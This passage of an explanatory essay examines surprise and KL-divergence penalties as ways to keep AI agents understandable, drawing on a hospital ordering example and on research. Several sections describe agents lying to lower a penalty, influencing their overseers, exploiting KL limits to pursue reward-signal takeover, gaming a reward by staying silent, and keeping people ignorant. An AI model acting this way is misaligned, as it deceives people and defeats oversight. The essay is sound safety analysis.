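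*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) studied a version with a single weight, α. The robot minimizes the number of corrections it makes to the observer's model, plus α times how much worse its plan is than its best one. The plan must be optimal according to the corrected model. A low α suits a Mars rover, which has little bandwidth for messages and may do better to act as people expect. As α rises, the robot explains more and gives up less performance. Once α equals the total number of differences between its own model and the observer's, the robot always carries out its best plan, with the shortest explanation that justifies it.

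Chakraborti and colleagues point out that this trade-off ignores the mental effort an observer needs to understand an explanation. A correction about a blocked corridor is easier to follow than one about how several hundred variables interact in a stock forecast. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* recommends that the penalty for an explanation include how hard it is to understand. For the pharmacists, this difficulty is probably most of the penalty. If it comes to more than 4 units, the agent should keep the old rule.

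Designers can sometimes change what people expect of a robot by changing its surroundings. The same book describes a restaurant robot that cannot fit between two tables, although customers expect it to take that route. Two barriers would lead them to expect the longer way round. The restaurant would install the barriers only once, whereas a robot that conforms to expectations by taking inefficient routes must do so on every trip. Taken to an extreme, this approach would mean locking the robot in a cage, which would make its behaviour perfectly explicable but prevent it from doing any work.

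### Where the probabilities come from

Designers need a way to calculate what the observer expects. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) builds on the observer-aware Markov decision process, a framework that Miura and Zilberstein published in 2021. Designers solve the planning problem as the observer imagines it, once for each goal or other hidden feature that the agent might have. They then calculate the observer's beliefs with Bayes' rule, as in the legibility formula, and the agent's reward depends on those beliefs.

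If a plan's probability falls exponentially with its cost, as in the earlier definitions, surprise becomes:

$$S(\pi) = \frac{\beta\,C(\pi)}{\ln 2} + \log_2 \sum_{\pi'} e^{-\beta C(\pi')}$$

Here β describes how strongly the observer expects efficient behaviour. If β is 0, the observer considers every plan equally likely. As β grows, the observer expects only the most efficient plans, and the surprise of any other plan rises without limit. The second term sums over all the plans the observer considers possible, which makes a plan more surprising when it has many good alternatives.

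Sreedharan and colleagues tested this effect by showing people the same robot plan on two nearly identical maps, one of which had more routes to the goal. Participants rated their surprise from 0 to 10, averaging 8.2 on the map with more routes and 7.6 on the other (p = 0.04). The direction of the difference fits the formula, but the difference is small and based on only 22 participants. The researchers had excluded another 12 who did not describe the expected route as a straight line.

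A penalty based on probabilities also depends on how finely designers divide up the plans. Plan A might have eight equally likely versions that differ only in the day on which the adjusted rule takes effect. If the observer model lists them separately, each has a probability of 1/16, a surprise of 4 bits and a score of 5 with both weights at 1. Plan B, listed as a single plan, still scores 7 and is chosen. Designers would first have to group plans whose differences do not matter to the observer.

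### A price or a limit

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of research questions, proposed either giving the agent a preference for minimising side effects or giving it a limited "budget" of impact. Designers can likewise either penalise surprise in a plan's score or set a limit on it. If the value of B rose from 14 to 1,000, the weighted score would favour B at any μ below 198, but a limit of 3 bits would still exclude it.

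A limit gives firmer protection, but it may leave the agent with no permitted plan. In the hospital, an impact limit of 0.5 excludes A, B and C, and a surprise limit of 2 bits excludes D. How strict a limit of zero is also depends on the units. The strict version in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* requires an inexplicability of zero, which permits any plan that the observer would consider optimal after the explanation. A limit of zero bits would be far stricter, because the observer would have to be certain of the plan in advance.

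Designers could also set a minimum task value and have the agent choose the least surprising plan that meets it. With impact limited to 1, the agent would choose plan A if the minimum were 10 and plan B if it were 12. This method suits designers who know how well the task must be done but not how much task value to give up to avoid each bit of surprise. *Unpredictable Planning Under Partial Observability* (2019) uses the same structure for the opposite aim. Its agent has to evade an outside observer, so it makes its future states as hard to predict as possible while keeping its expected reward above a threshold.

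*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) offers a way to set a limit from data. The method starts with an old policy known to be safe and a new one that performs better. It limits how much more likely the new policy can make an action than the old policy did, and calibrates that limit on records of the old policy's actions and constraint violations. If people have worked alongside the old policy for years, it may approximate what they expect, although it is not a model of a human observer. The records would have to include cases where people were confused, since the method can only control the kinds of failure that someone has recorded.

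### Surprising actions and surprising outcomes

Like the predictability score, a penalty on surprising deliveries would miss the opaque decisions behind them. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) takes this outcome-based approach, training agents so that their next state is easy to predict from their past states, and reports near-optimal rewards in robotics and driving tasks. The entropy rate is the average surprise per step for an observer who already knows how the agent behaves. An agent that always applied the opaque rule could therefore have an entropy rate near zero. Its regularity would make the rule easier to learn, but a pharmacist meeting the rule for the first time would still be surprised by 6 bits.

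Penalizing outcomes can also give an agent a reason to interfere with other people, since outcomes depend partly on what they do. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), which introduced relative reachability, includes a simulated conveyor belt carrying a dish of sushi to a hungry person. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, the agent has a reason to stop the person from eating the sushi, because eating it is an irreversible change. Similarly, an ordering agent could reduce a penalty on surprising outcomes by preventing pharmacists from placing unusual orders. Penalizing only surprising actions by the agent removes that incentive, but then an ordinary action with a bizarre consequence goes unpenalized.

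Neither version distinguishes good surprises from bad ones. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) makes a similar point about impact with the example of a production plant penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Such a penalty is the same for a tonne of harmless waste as for a tonne of poison. Likewise, a surprise penalty is the same for an unexpected saving as for an unexpected shortage if the two are equally improbable.

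### Choosing the observer

An expert may expect a plan that surprises other observers. Suppose a specialist in stock control gives A a probability of 1/2, B 1/4, and C and D 1/8 each. B now has a surprise of 2 bits and scores 11, against 8 for A. If designers average the specialist's surprise with the pharmacists', B has a surprise of 4 bits and scores 9, against 8 for A. If they use the higher of the two surprise values for each plan, A scores 8 and B scores 7. The second rule protects the pharmacists but gives up 4 units of task value.

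How surprising a plan is depends on the observer's access to the agent as well as their expertise. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) compared ways of forecasting agents' behaviour and found that using their internal plans was particularly useful when the agents planned explicitly. An engineer who can inspect those plans may not be surprised by an order that the pharmacists could not have anticipated. An observer model based on the engineer would therefore understate how much the agent surprises the people who work with it.

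The least informed observer can give the weakest protection, because a penalty on improbable plans can protect only the expectations that people still have. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* represents less informed users by removing facts from the planning model. A user with no facts left believes that every plan is feasible. If this user also has no idea which plans are better, each of the four hospital plans has a probability of 1/4 and a surprise of 2 bits. The surprise penalty then doesn't change the ranking, and the agent picks B.

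*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* multiplies the penalty by a factor γ with each repetition to represent how surprise fades. Suppose the agent must choose A or B and repeat it ten times, with both weights at 1. If the observer model stays frozen, A scores 80 in total and B scores 70. If surprise fades with γ = 0.8, the penalties over ten repetitions add up to about 4.5 times the initial one. A then scores about 86 and B about 103, so the agent picks B even though nobody has explained anything. With these numbers, four repetitions are enough to make the agent choose B.

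Freezing the observer model prevents this, but it removes the benefit of an honest explanation. Pharmacists who had studied the new rule and could apply it correctly would still count as surprised. One compromise is to update the model only after people have shown they can predict or check the agent's decisions on test cases the agent did not choose.

### Scoring each step or the whole plan

The surprise of a plan equals the sum of the surprises of its steps, each judged given the steps before it, by the chain rule of probability. A penalty proportional to the total is therefore the same whether designers calculate it all at once or step by step, but the choice matters if they use a limit or an average. The 6 bits for plan B might come from a single step or from sixty steps of 0.1 bits each. A limit of 1 bit per step would stop the first version and permit the second, which is closer to the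 gradual drift that Christiano described.

A limit on the total would catch both versions, but it would also penalize plans for being long. A routine plan of 1,000 steps, each of which the observer considers 99% likely, has a total surprise of 14.5 bits. Averaging over the steps corrects for length, but a single strange step barely changes the average of a long plan. An agent doing long tasks would probably need both a limit on individual steps and a limit on the total that allows for the task's length.

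*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* also describes a setting in which the observer cares about the agent's behaviour only from step *k* onwards. This would suit a robot that has to make some awkward movements before starting work. It would be a poor choice if an exempt step could do irreversible damage.

### Evaluation instead of prediction

Designers could penalize plans that people cannot evaluate, without penalizing plans for being unpredictable. This matters when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Hardly anyone could predict the prime factors of a very large number, but multiplying them is enough to confirm them. In the hospital example, designers might replace the plan's probability with the probability that the pharmacists, given the plan and a day to study it, could establish whether it was sound. If that probability is 1/2 for plan B, the penalty is 1 bit and B scores 12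 with both weights at 1. Plan A, a familiar plan that the pharmacists could always check, would score 9, so the agent would pick B even though nobody expected it. If the probability for B is 1/64, B scores 7 and the agent picks A.

This kind of penalty would permit useful surprises, such as a cheaper supplier that nobody had considered, as long as the pharmacists could verify the saving. It would still penalize the factory's Friday waste releases, which the residents can foresee but cannot assess. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, pairs similar concerns in written guidance. It recommends reducing the harm from a model's errors by controlling side effects and giving users the information they need to make informed decisions.

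A penalty for plans that people cannot evaluate is harder to calculate than a surprise penalty. Designers can estimate surprise from a model of what the observer expects. To measure whether people can evaluate plans, they would have to ask the pharmacists, or a weaker AI model standing in for them, to judge many plans whose quality the designers already knew. The designers would have no correct verdict to compare with for plans that nobody knows how to assess, so the agent could score well with plans that merely looked sound.

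## Arguments about whether such a penalty would preserve understanding

### Predicting an agent and understanding the world

A surprise penalty protects people's ability to foresee what one agent will do, but Christiano worried that people would lose track of the world as a whole, which many agents change at once. That can happen even when every agent is simple and predictable.

Suppose forty hospitals each have an agent that orders medicine, and every pharmacist knows that the agent orders 10% more the next week if the wholesaler delivers less than the hospital ordered. One week a lorry breaks down and all forty hospitals receive slightly less than they ordered. Their agents all order 10% more, the wholesaler cannot fill the larger orders, so the agents raise them again. After eight weeks the orders have more than doubled, although the hospitals are using no more medicine than before. Each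 pharmacist correctly predicted their own agent's order every week, so the surprise penalty stayed close to zero, but perhaps none of them knows why there is a shortage.

Impact penalties can miss combined effects in a similar way. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a problem that the researcher Stuart Armstrong noticed. Two AI systems share a task, and either would finish it alone if the other stopped. However much they change together, each system's measured impact is close to zero compared with doing nothing, because the other would have done the work anyway. A surprise penalty on each system would not fix this, since it also applies to systems one at a time.

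*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human work and judgement. As AI replaces both, these institutions could drift away from what people want even if every AI system does what its designers specified. Markets might move too fast for people to take part in, and laws might become too complex to follow without AI. A surprise penalty would be part of each system's specification, so the systems could satisfy it throughout the drift.

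This argument from incentives has critics. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption could fail if the loss of understanding caused failures serious enough to slow everyone down. In the hospital example, though, the slowdown would come only after the shortage.

One could also reply that nobody has ever understood the whole world. As Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, no one has the time or ability to master every subject, so people depend on the expertise of others. Patients already take medicines that only a pharmacist understands. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) considers this objection as it applies to science and answers that scientists have to share their understanding with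 each other and pass it on to newcomers, which they cannot do with AI results that none of them can follow. By this standard, it would be enough for somebody at the wholesaler to understand how the forty ordering rules interact. But a penalty on forty separate plans gives no agent a reason to ensure that anyone does.

Testing people directly would avoid the need to infer their understanding from an agent's plans. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose such tests for companies that use AI to develop AI. They think the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too difficult for experts. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. As a group, they would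 need to thoroughly understand its design and how the code behaves, but they would not have to explain a model's inner workings better than the rest of the industry can. If they failed, they would have to stop developing that work, and hold back any release that depended on it, until they had remedied the failure.

Audits like these could detect a loss of understanding that had built up through predictable steps. But to catch the hospitals' problem, the auditors would have to ask pharmacists about the wholesaler and the other hospitals, not just about their own agent.

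### Changing what the observer expects

An agent that lowers its surprise penalty by changing what people expect may score higher by lying than by explaining. In the earlier example, explaining the opaque rule raised its probability to 1/2 and its score to 12, before subtracting effort. If an honest explanation takes 3 units of effort, the score falls to 9. The agent could instead tell the pharmacists, falsely, that a regulator now requires the rule. If they believe it, the probability also rises to 1/2, but the lie takes only 0.5 units of effort, so the score is 11.5. Penalizing explanations that are hard to understand, which is otherwise sensible, makes lying more attractive because an invented reason is much easier to follow than the truth about thousands of variables.

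The planning methods described earlier assume honest messages, because they choose among corrections that bring the observer's model closer to the agent's own. The mathematics does not depend on that assumption. Dragan's *Legible Robot Motion Planning* extends the legibility formalism to deceptive motion. It also studies what Dragan calls familiarization, in which the robot trains the observer's expectations. Familiarization can be entirely honest, as when people watch a robot arm until they know how it tends to move. But to plan either familiarization or deceptive motion, a robot needs a model of how people's beliefs respond to what it does, and a model that works well for teaching people also works well for deceiving them.

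True explanations can also leave people worse off. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) contrasts search engines, which give people several sources to compare, with chatbots, which give a single fluent answer. It warns that users who always have an explanation may keep the illusion of understanding but lose the ability to audit the explanation, because they cannot see where it came from. An agent that explained every order this way could incur a very low surprise penalty even if pharmacists could no longer catch a mistake.

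Freezing the observer model would remove the reward for both persuasion and honest teaching. Designers might instead penalize any difference between what people believe and what they would have believed if the agent had done nothing. This could be worse, because if pharmacists would learn something by watching the new rule at work, the agent would have a reason to hide it from them. Arbital describes an extreme example of this problem with impact penalties, in which an AI alters its programmers so that they behave as they would have if the AI had done nothing.

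The earlier compromise works better against false explanations, because designers update the observer model only after people have shown they can predict or check the agent's decisions. Suppose pharmacists correctly predict 5 of 20 unseen orders before any explanation, 16 after an honest explanation, and still only 5 after the lie about the regulator. If designers update the observer model from these results, the lie no longer lowers the penalty.

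This would not stop every kind of persuasion. The agent might convince the pharmacists that shortages of a certain drug do not matter. They would forecast as accurately as before but stop objecting to plans that caused such shortages. The agent could also try to influence the people who set the tests. Arbital notes that an agent that plans across several tasks has a reason to steer its programmers towards tasks with less impact, or to seek out side effects that they will approve by mistake. Designers could fix the observer model during each task and let people update it between tasks, but that removes the incentive only if the agent does not care about its scores on later tasks.

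### Predictable actions and predictable outcomes

A more capable agent may find plans that even honest and well-informed observers would never have thought of. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. To build a program that played better than people, its programmers therefore had to give up the ability to foresee its exact moves, though they could still be confident that it would try to win.

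Measured in bits, Deep Blue's moves can be far more surprising than its win. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves each turn and an observer gives each a probability of 5%. Every move has a surprise of 4.3 bits, which adds up to 173 bits over 40 moves. If the same observer is 99% sure that Deep Blue will win, the win has a surprise of about 0.01 bits.

Yudkowsky contrasts Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random with the probability that the observer assigns to Deep Blue making it. The observer has the same expectations about each program's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An improbable move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the program has probably found something better than the observer's best idea. A surprise penalty would be the same for both moves, so it would discourage many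 of a very capable agent's best ideas.

How much this reduces the agent's capability depends on how strict the penalty is. A limit of zero bits would rule out every such idea, but a weighted penalty would not. A move with a probability of 1/32 is 4 bits more surprising than one with a probability of 1/2, so the agent would choose it if it was worth at least 4μ more. The agent would therefore play as expected most of the time and surprise people only when the gain was large enough. An agent also doesn't always have to find better plans than people can to be useful. It might apply a rule that the pharmacists know to ten thousand orders a night. Arbital also makes an exception for very simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best possible play and a stronger player could not surprise them.

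Penalizing surprising outcomes instead would leave the agent free to find new methods. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a paper on penalties for departing from trusted behaviour, argued for this kind of freedom. The commenter wrote that people might reasonably reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took some steps they would never have taken themselves.

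Letting an agent take surprising actions is riskier outside chess. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written the criterion it used to choose moves. Designers who are unsure what goal an agent has learned cannot be nearly as confident about where its unfamiliar actions will lead. Winning is also all that matters in a game of chess, but an agent told to keep a hospital stocked might do so by leaving a neighbouring one short of supplies. An impact penalty could discourage some of that damage, so designers have a reason to keep it if they relax the penalty on surprising actions.

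Outcomes are not always easier to predict than actions. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives the example of the weather, a chaotic system in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. After about ten days, detailed simulations predict it less accurately than historical averages do. In such a system, an agent could lower its penalty for surprising outcomes by taking more control of events. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that builds a weather-control system so that its later actions will not disturb the weather. The weather would become much easier for people to predict, but they would have lost control of it.

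When an agent builds another agent, nobody can approve the new agent's actions one at a time. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, whoever approves a successor's design has to do so without knowing exactly what it will observe or do. They would need to evaluate the design itself, and could use tests and arguments about how it works.

### Staying close to a learned model of trusted behaviour

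Nobody could ask pharmacists to estimate a probability for every plan an agent considers. Designers would probably train a model on records of how people behave and use it in place of the observer. Language-model developers already do something similar. They often start with a base model that predicts human text, then train it further by reinforcement learning while penalizing it for moving away from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

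$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\beta(x)}$$

Here π(*x*) is the probability that the agent produces behaviour *x*, and β(*x*) is the probability of *x* under the base model. If the agent always follows one plan, the KL divergence equals the surprise of that plan under the base model. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) states that all leading language models at the time had this kind of penalty. Practice varies more than that suggests. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert notes that developers use different methods to limit drift when they train models on answers that a program can verify.

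Cohen and colleagues found that an agent can stay close to a learned model of people's behaviour and still act unlike those people. Suppose hospital staff never disable the stock alarm, but a model trained on their records gives that action a probability of 1 in 1,000 because the records don't rule it out. The model is excellent by the usual standard, since the KL divergence from the staff's behaviour to the model is only 0.001 nats. Disabling the alarm would have infinite surprise under the staff's true behaviour, but it has a surprise of only 6.9 nats under the model, which a large reward could easily outweigh.

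Their main theorem concerns an ideal learner, written ξ, that considers every computable explanation of the trusted behaviour and gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs. *U* is the agent's utility function, which scores what happens up to some future time. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. Suppose an event *E* occurs for the first time after a history *h*. Then for any value *v* below the best that the agent could achieve, there is a policy π that achieves more than *v* and satisfies:

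$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) < \frac{d+K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)}{\log 2}$$

The constant *d* covers a small amount of code for searching through policies. The search also needs *v*ξ(*h*), which is *v* multiplied by the probability the learner assigned to the history. If the utility function and the new event are both simple to describe, the agent can achieve almost the highest possible utility while staying close to the learner. The limit does not depend on how careful the trusted people were or how long the agent keeps acting.

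The proof pairs every explanation of the trusted behaviour with a second version that predicts the same behaviour until *E* happens, and near-optimal pursuit of *U* from then on. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second version starts with at least 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) of the first one's weight. Because *E* has never happened, the two versions have made identical predictions, so past data cannot favour either one. When *E* does happen, about a millionth of the learner's total weight is on explanations that predict the behaviour the agent wants to adopt. Adopting that behaviour therefore causes at most about 20 bits of total surprise, however long the agent continues it.

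This is a problem for designers who let the limit on total surprise grow with the length of a task. If the limit grew at the earlier rate of 14.5 bits for every 1,000 routine steps, an agent that had used none of its allowance could make the switch after about 1,400 steps without exceeding the limit.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. No computer can run the ideal learner, and the theorem shows only that a suitable policy exists, not that training will find it. The policy is dangerous only if near-maximal utility is itself dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward signal. But more data would help very little. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering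 new road conditions even though their developers have enormous datasets.

One experiment tested the argument in practice by training a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher talking to a student. The reward was higher when another model rated the student's replies as more positive. The total KL divergence from the original model over the whole conversation was limited to 10 or 20 nats, depending on the agent. The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward, and once both sides had stopped talking, staying silent added little to the divergence. When GPT-3.5 compared the conversations, it judged the original model better than the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time.

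A limit of 10 nats permits behaviour that the original model would produce roughly once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that real teachers ignore their students even that often, so the agents had probably moved further from human behaviour than the limit suggested. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same limit. The result comes from only a few training runs, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not test the whole theory. The policy in the theorem is simple because it is optimal, whereas silence was simple for other reasons.

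Cohen and colleagues also propose a remedy, a cautious model that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the trusted people's behaviour gives it. Suppose one explanation gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The cautious model uses 0.6 and 0.1, and with the remaining probability of 0.3 it asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the cautious model never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted people would. Any agent that stays within a KL limit of the cautious model is therefore within the same limit of the trusted people's behaviour. But nobody knows how to compute this model efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues accept that it could prevent an AI from reaching the highest levels of performance.

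*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that an agent can learn safely by asking a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations, even if some mistakes are irreversible. Over time, the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's and it asks for help less and less often. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation applies to similar ones. The guarantee also becomes weak in complicated environments, because the bound on total losses grows with time *T* as *T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup>, where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound on average loss per step after a million steps is about 0.03 with one dimension and 0.53 with ten.

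Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would not preserve people's understanding, though it would protect them from the agent's mistakes. As the agent becomes self-sufficient, the mentor sees fewer of its decisions and gets less practice at making such decisions. The agent stops asking the mentor once it is familiar with a situation, whether or not people still understand that situation.

A different measure of distance could also help. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), which predates Cohen and colleagues' paper, recommends the chi-squared divergence, applied to the situations an agent reaches as well as its actions. This measure rises much faster than KL divergence when an agent relies on something to which the base model assigns a very low probability. If an agent takes an action half the time that the base model takes once in 1,000, the KL divergence is 2.8 nats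 and the chi-squared divergence is 249. If the base model takes the action once in a million, they rise to 6.2 nats and about 250,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, if the reward is correlated with what designers want under the base policy's behaviour, a chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on how much the true result improves. In simulations, including traffic control and blood glucose regulation, applying the penalty to situations prevented more damage from flawed rewards than applying it to actions alone. But their guarantee is relative to the base policy and does not show that a learned base policy matches the people it imitates. A measure that heavily penalizes very rare actions would also make it harder for an agent to use a good idea that nobody had tried.

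Scoring situations as well as actions addresses a complaint practitioners have made about the usual penalty. A commenter on *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspected that the penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans. In the discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, another reader suggested checking whether behaviour looks normal in a high-level summary as well as word by word. This resembles the choice between scoring deliveries and scoring ordering decisions. An agent that had to look normal at both levels would have fewer ways to exploit the model.

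None of this shows that imitation itself is unsafe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), two of the same researchers reject several arguments that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would pose a risk of human extinction. The theorem concerns an agent that pursues a reward and uses the imitation to limit what it does. A surprise penalty would use the imitation in the same way.

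### Developers who do without the penalty

If the penalty reduces capability, developers who use it may lose business to those who do not. Suppose two medical suppliers start out the same size. One uses only plans its staff can follow and grows 10% a year, while the other uses opaque plans and grows 14%. After ten years the first has 41% of their combined business, and after twenty it has 33%. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to face the same pressure, since a country that relies on people for defence or economic planning could fall behind one that relies on AI.

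They also expect companies and workers to invest less in human skills once they believe AI will take over a task, even before it does. A hospital that expected to fully automate its ordering might stop training pharmacists in stock control. Fewer people each year would then have clear expectations for a surprise penalty to protect.

AI companies already show some of the signs. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic stated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning it completes most of a task while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition does not require the person to understand the work. They also examined leading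 open-source AI projects and found that output had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code. Fewer comments suggest less attention, though reviewers may have had less to object to. The figures do not show that competition caused the change, since developers might read less code because the tools have improved.

The competition argument applies to any safety measure that reduces performance, and the usual answer is to make the measure compulsory for everyone. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough. They warn that regulators may come to depend on AI for their own reviews, and that relying on the state to control AI in the economy makes people more dependent on the state staying responsive to them. A rule that applied in only one country would also put that country's companies at a disadvantage to foreign competitors.

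The pressure would be weaker if protecting understanding took little effort. Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing only a sample of a company's work for this reason. They expect people who know they might have to explain their work to try harder to understand it. Recent proposals to slow AI development would tie its pace to measures such as AI capabilities or the computing power used for research. According to Bodkin and colleagues, none of them would require developers to show that the people responsible understand what they are building.

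A regulator would have difficulty enforcing a surprise penalty. A company could weaken it by lowering the weight μ, choosing an expert as the observer, or grouping plans so that unusual ones looked ordinary. An outsider would have trouble noticing any of these changes. An auditor could instead ask staff to explain their work, which does not require access to the agent's reward function. If failing an audit halted a release, companies would have a commercial reason to train agents whose work their staff could follow, and might then adopt a surprise penalty voluntarily.

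## Simulated agents that protect human knowledge or act as expected

Developers are more likely to accept a penalty that protects people's understanding if it reduces performance only a little. Researchers have studied this loss of performance in small simulations, mostly between 2015 and 2023. Some simulated agents try to leave people's knowledge intact, while others try to act as people expect or in ways that are easy to predict.

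### Side effects on knowledge and belief

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) treats unintended changes to people's knowledge and beliefs as the same kind of safety problem as a broken vase. Reward functions in reinforcement learning usually depend on the state of the world, not on what people believe about it, so an agent has no reason to avoid such changes.

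They give several everyday examples. Someone eats the chocolate cake in the fridge, and a housemate who still plans to have it after dinner now holds a false belief. Someone changes a password, leaving the account's owner ignorant of how to log in. Even a true belief can do harm. Bob wrongly thinks the mall is closed, and does not realize that a pandemic has made it unsafe. If his virtual assistant correctly tells him it is open, he may go there and catch the disease.

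Klassen and colleagues count a belief as knowledge only if it is true, so people can lose knowledge without changing their minds. For example, a housemate loses knowledge if the cake is gone but they still believe it is there. A penalty on changes in belief would not capture this loss.

In *Epistemic Side Effects*, a talk about the same work, McIlraith (2023) argued that side effects on beliefs may be more dangerous than physical ones, because people can see a broken vase and respond to it but cannot inspect someone else's beliefs.

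### Rewarding a robot for what a person can do next

The method in the paper gives a robot extra reward for leaving a person able to do well at their own task. The robot acts first and can see everything. The person acts afterwards and can see only part of the world. At the robot's last step, its reward is:

$$r' = \alpha_1\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \gamma\,\alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}_{V\sim P}\left[V(h,s_{t+1})\right]$$

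Here *r* is the robot's ordinary reward for the step, and at earlier steps the robot receives only that term. *V* is the total reward the person can expect from then on. It depends on the final state and on *h*, the history of what the person has observed, because the person acts on what they have observed but the results also depend on the actual state. For example, if the robot has moved the plates, a person who saw this will go straight to the new cupboard, but one who didn't will search the old cupboard first.

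The robot does not know what the person wants, so it averages over a probability distribution *P* of possible value functions. α₁ is the weight on the robot's task, α₂ is the weight on the person's prospects, and γ is the discount factor.

The extra term rewards a robot for helping as well as for avoiding harm. Klassen and colleagues note that designers can cap the term at the value the starting state had for the person. With the cap, however, the robot has no reason to teach people anything that would leave them better off than at the start.

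### Five experiments in a kitchen

Klassen and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen with an oven, a fridge and two cupboards. A robot prepares a meal and leaves, then a person comes in to fetch something. Each action reduces the reward of whoever performs it by 1 unit. The person cannot see inside closed cupboards and does not watch the robot at work.

The researchers compared the method with two baselines. One robot received only its task reward. Another also received the extra term but calculated it as if the person could see everything, so it considered physical side effects but ignored the person's beliefs. The table shows how much reward the person lost in each experiment because of the robot's behaviour, where −∞ means they could not finish their task.

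| Experiment | Task reward only | Person assumed to see everything | Person's limited view taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wants dishes, will search both cupboards | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: wants utensils, will search both cupboards | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C: wants dishes, will search only one cupboard | −∞ | 0 | 0 |
| D: may slip on a wet floor | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| E: may eat expired food | −8 | −8 | 0 |

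In experiments A to C, the utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs both for its cooking, and its quickest option is to leave everything in the corner cupboard afterwards. The robot that assumed the person had perfect vision put everything in the right-hand cupboard, because a person who could see through the doors would reach it in fewer steps. The robot that allowed for the person's limited view returned each item to where the person expected to find it, which left the robot 4 units worse off.

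In experiment D, the person cannot see that the floor is wet but can see a warning sign. The robot with the full method walked around the sign, at a cost of 2 units, while the other two robots knocked it over. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith explain in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, an earlier version of the paper, why the extra term did not help the robot that assumed perfect vision. That robot calculated the person's prospects as if they could see the water, so a fallen sign made no difference to its calculation.

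Experiments D and E are the most directly relevant to the gap in impact penalties. In both, a robot that accounted for physical side effects but not for beliefs did exactly as badly as one with no safeguard. The full method prevented losses of 10 and 8, though the robot had to take a few extra steps.

The result in experiment A depends on the weights, which were 1 for the robot's task and 4.01 for the person's prospects. With everything left in the corner cupboard, the person loses 7 if they want dishes and nothing if they want utensils. The robot considered the two equally likely, so the expected loss was 3.5. With equal weights, the robot would not have given up 4 units to avoid that loss, and the person would have had to search for the dishes.

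In experiment C, the robot wrongly assumed that the person would check a second cupboard. It therefore estimated the harm to the person from a misplaced dish at 7 at most, when in fact the person would have failed altogether. The robot put the dishes back, which protected the person anyway. A person whose beliefs are still true can succeed even with a strategy the robot did not foresee, which is a reason to protect knowledge as well as the outcomes that an agent predicts.

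Experiment E is less reassuring. The right-hand cupboard contains expired food that the person does not know about. If the robot leaves the door open, the person sees the food, spends 3 units of effort on it and loses another 5 by falling ill. The robot with the full method closes the door. It has no action for telling the person that the food has expired, so it protects them by keeping them ignorant. A more capable agent with the same reward might hide information whenever it predicted that people would use it badly.

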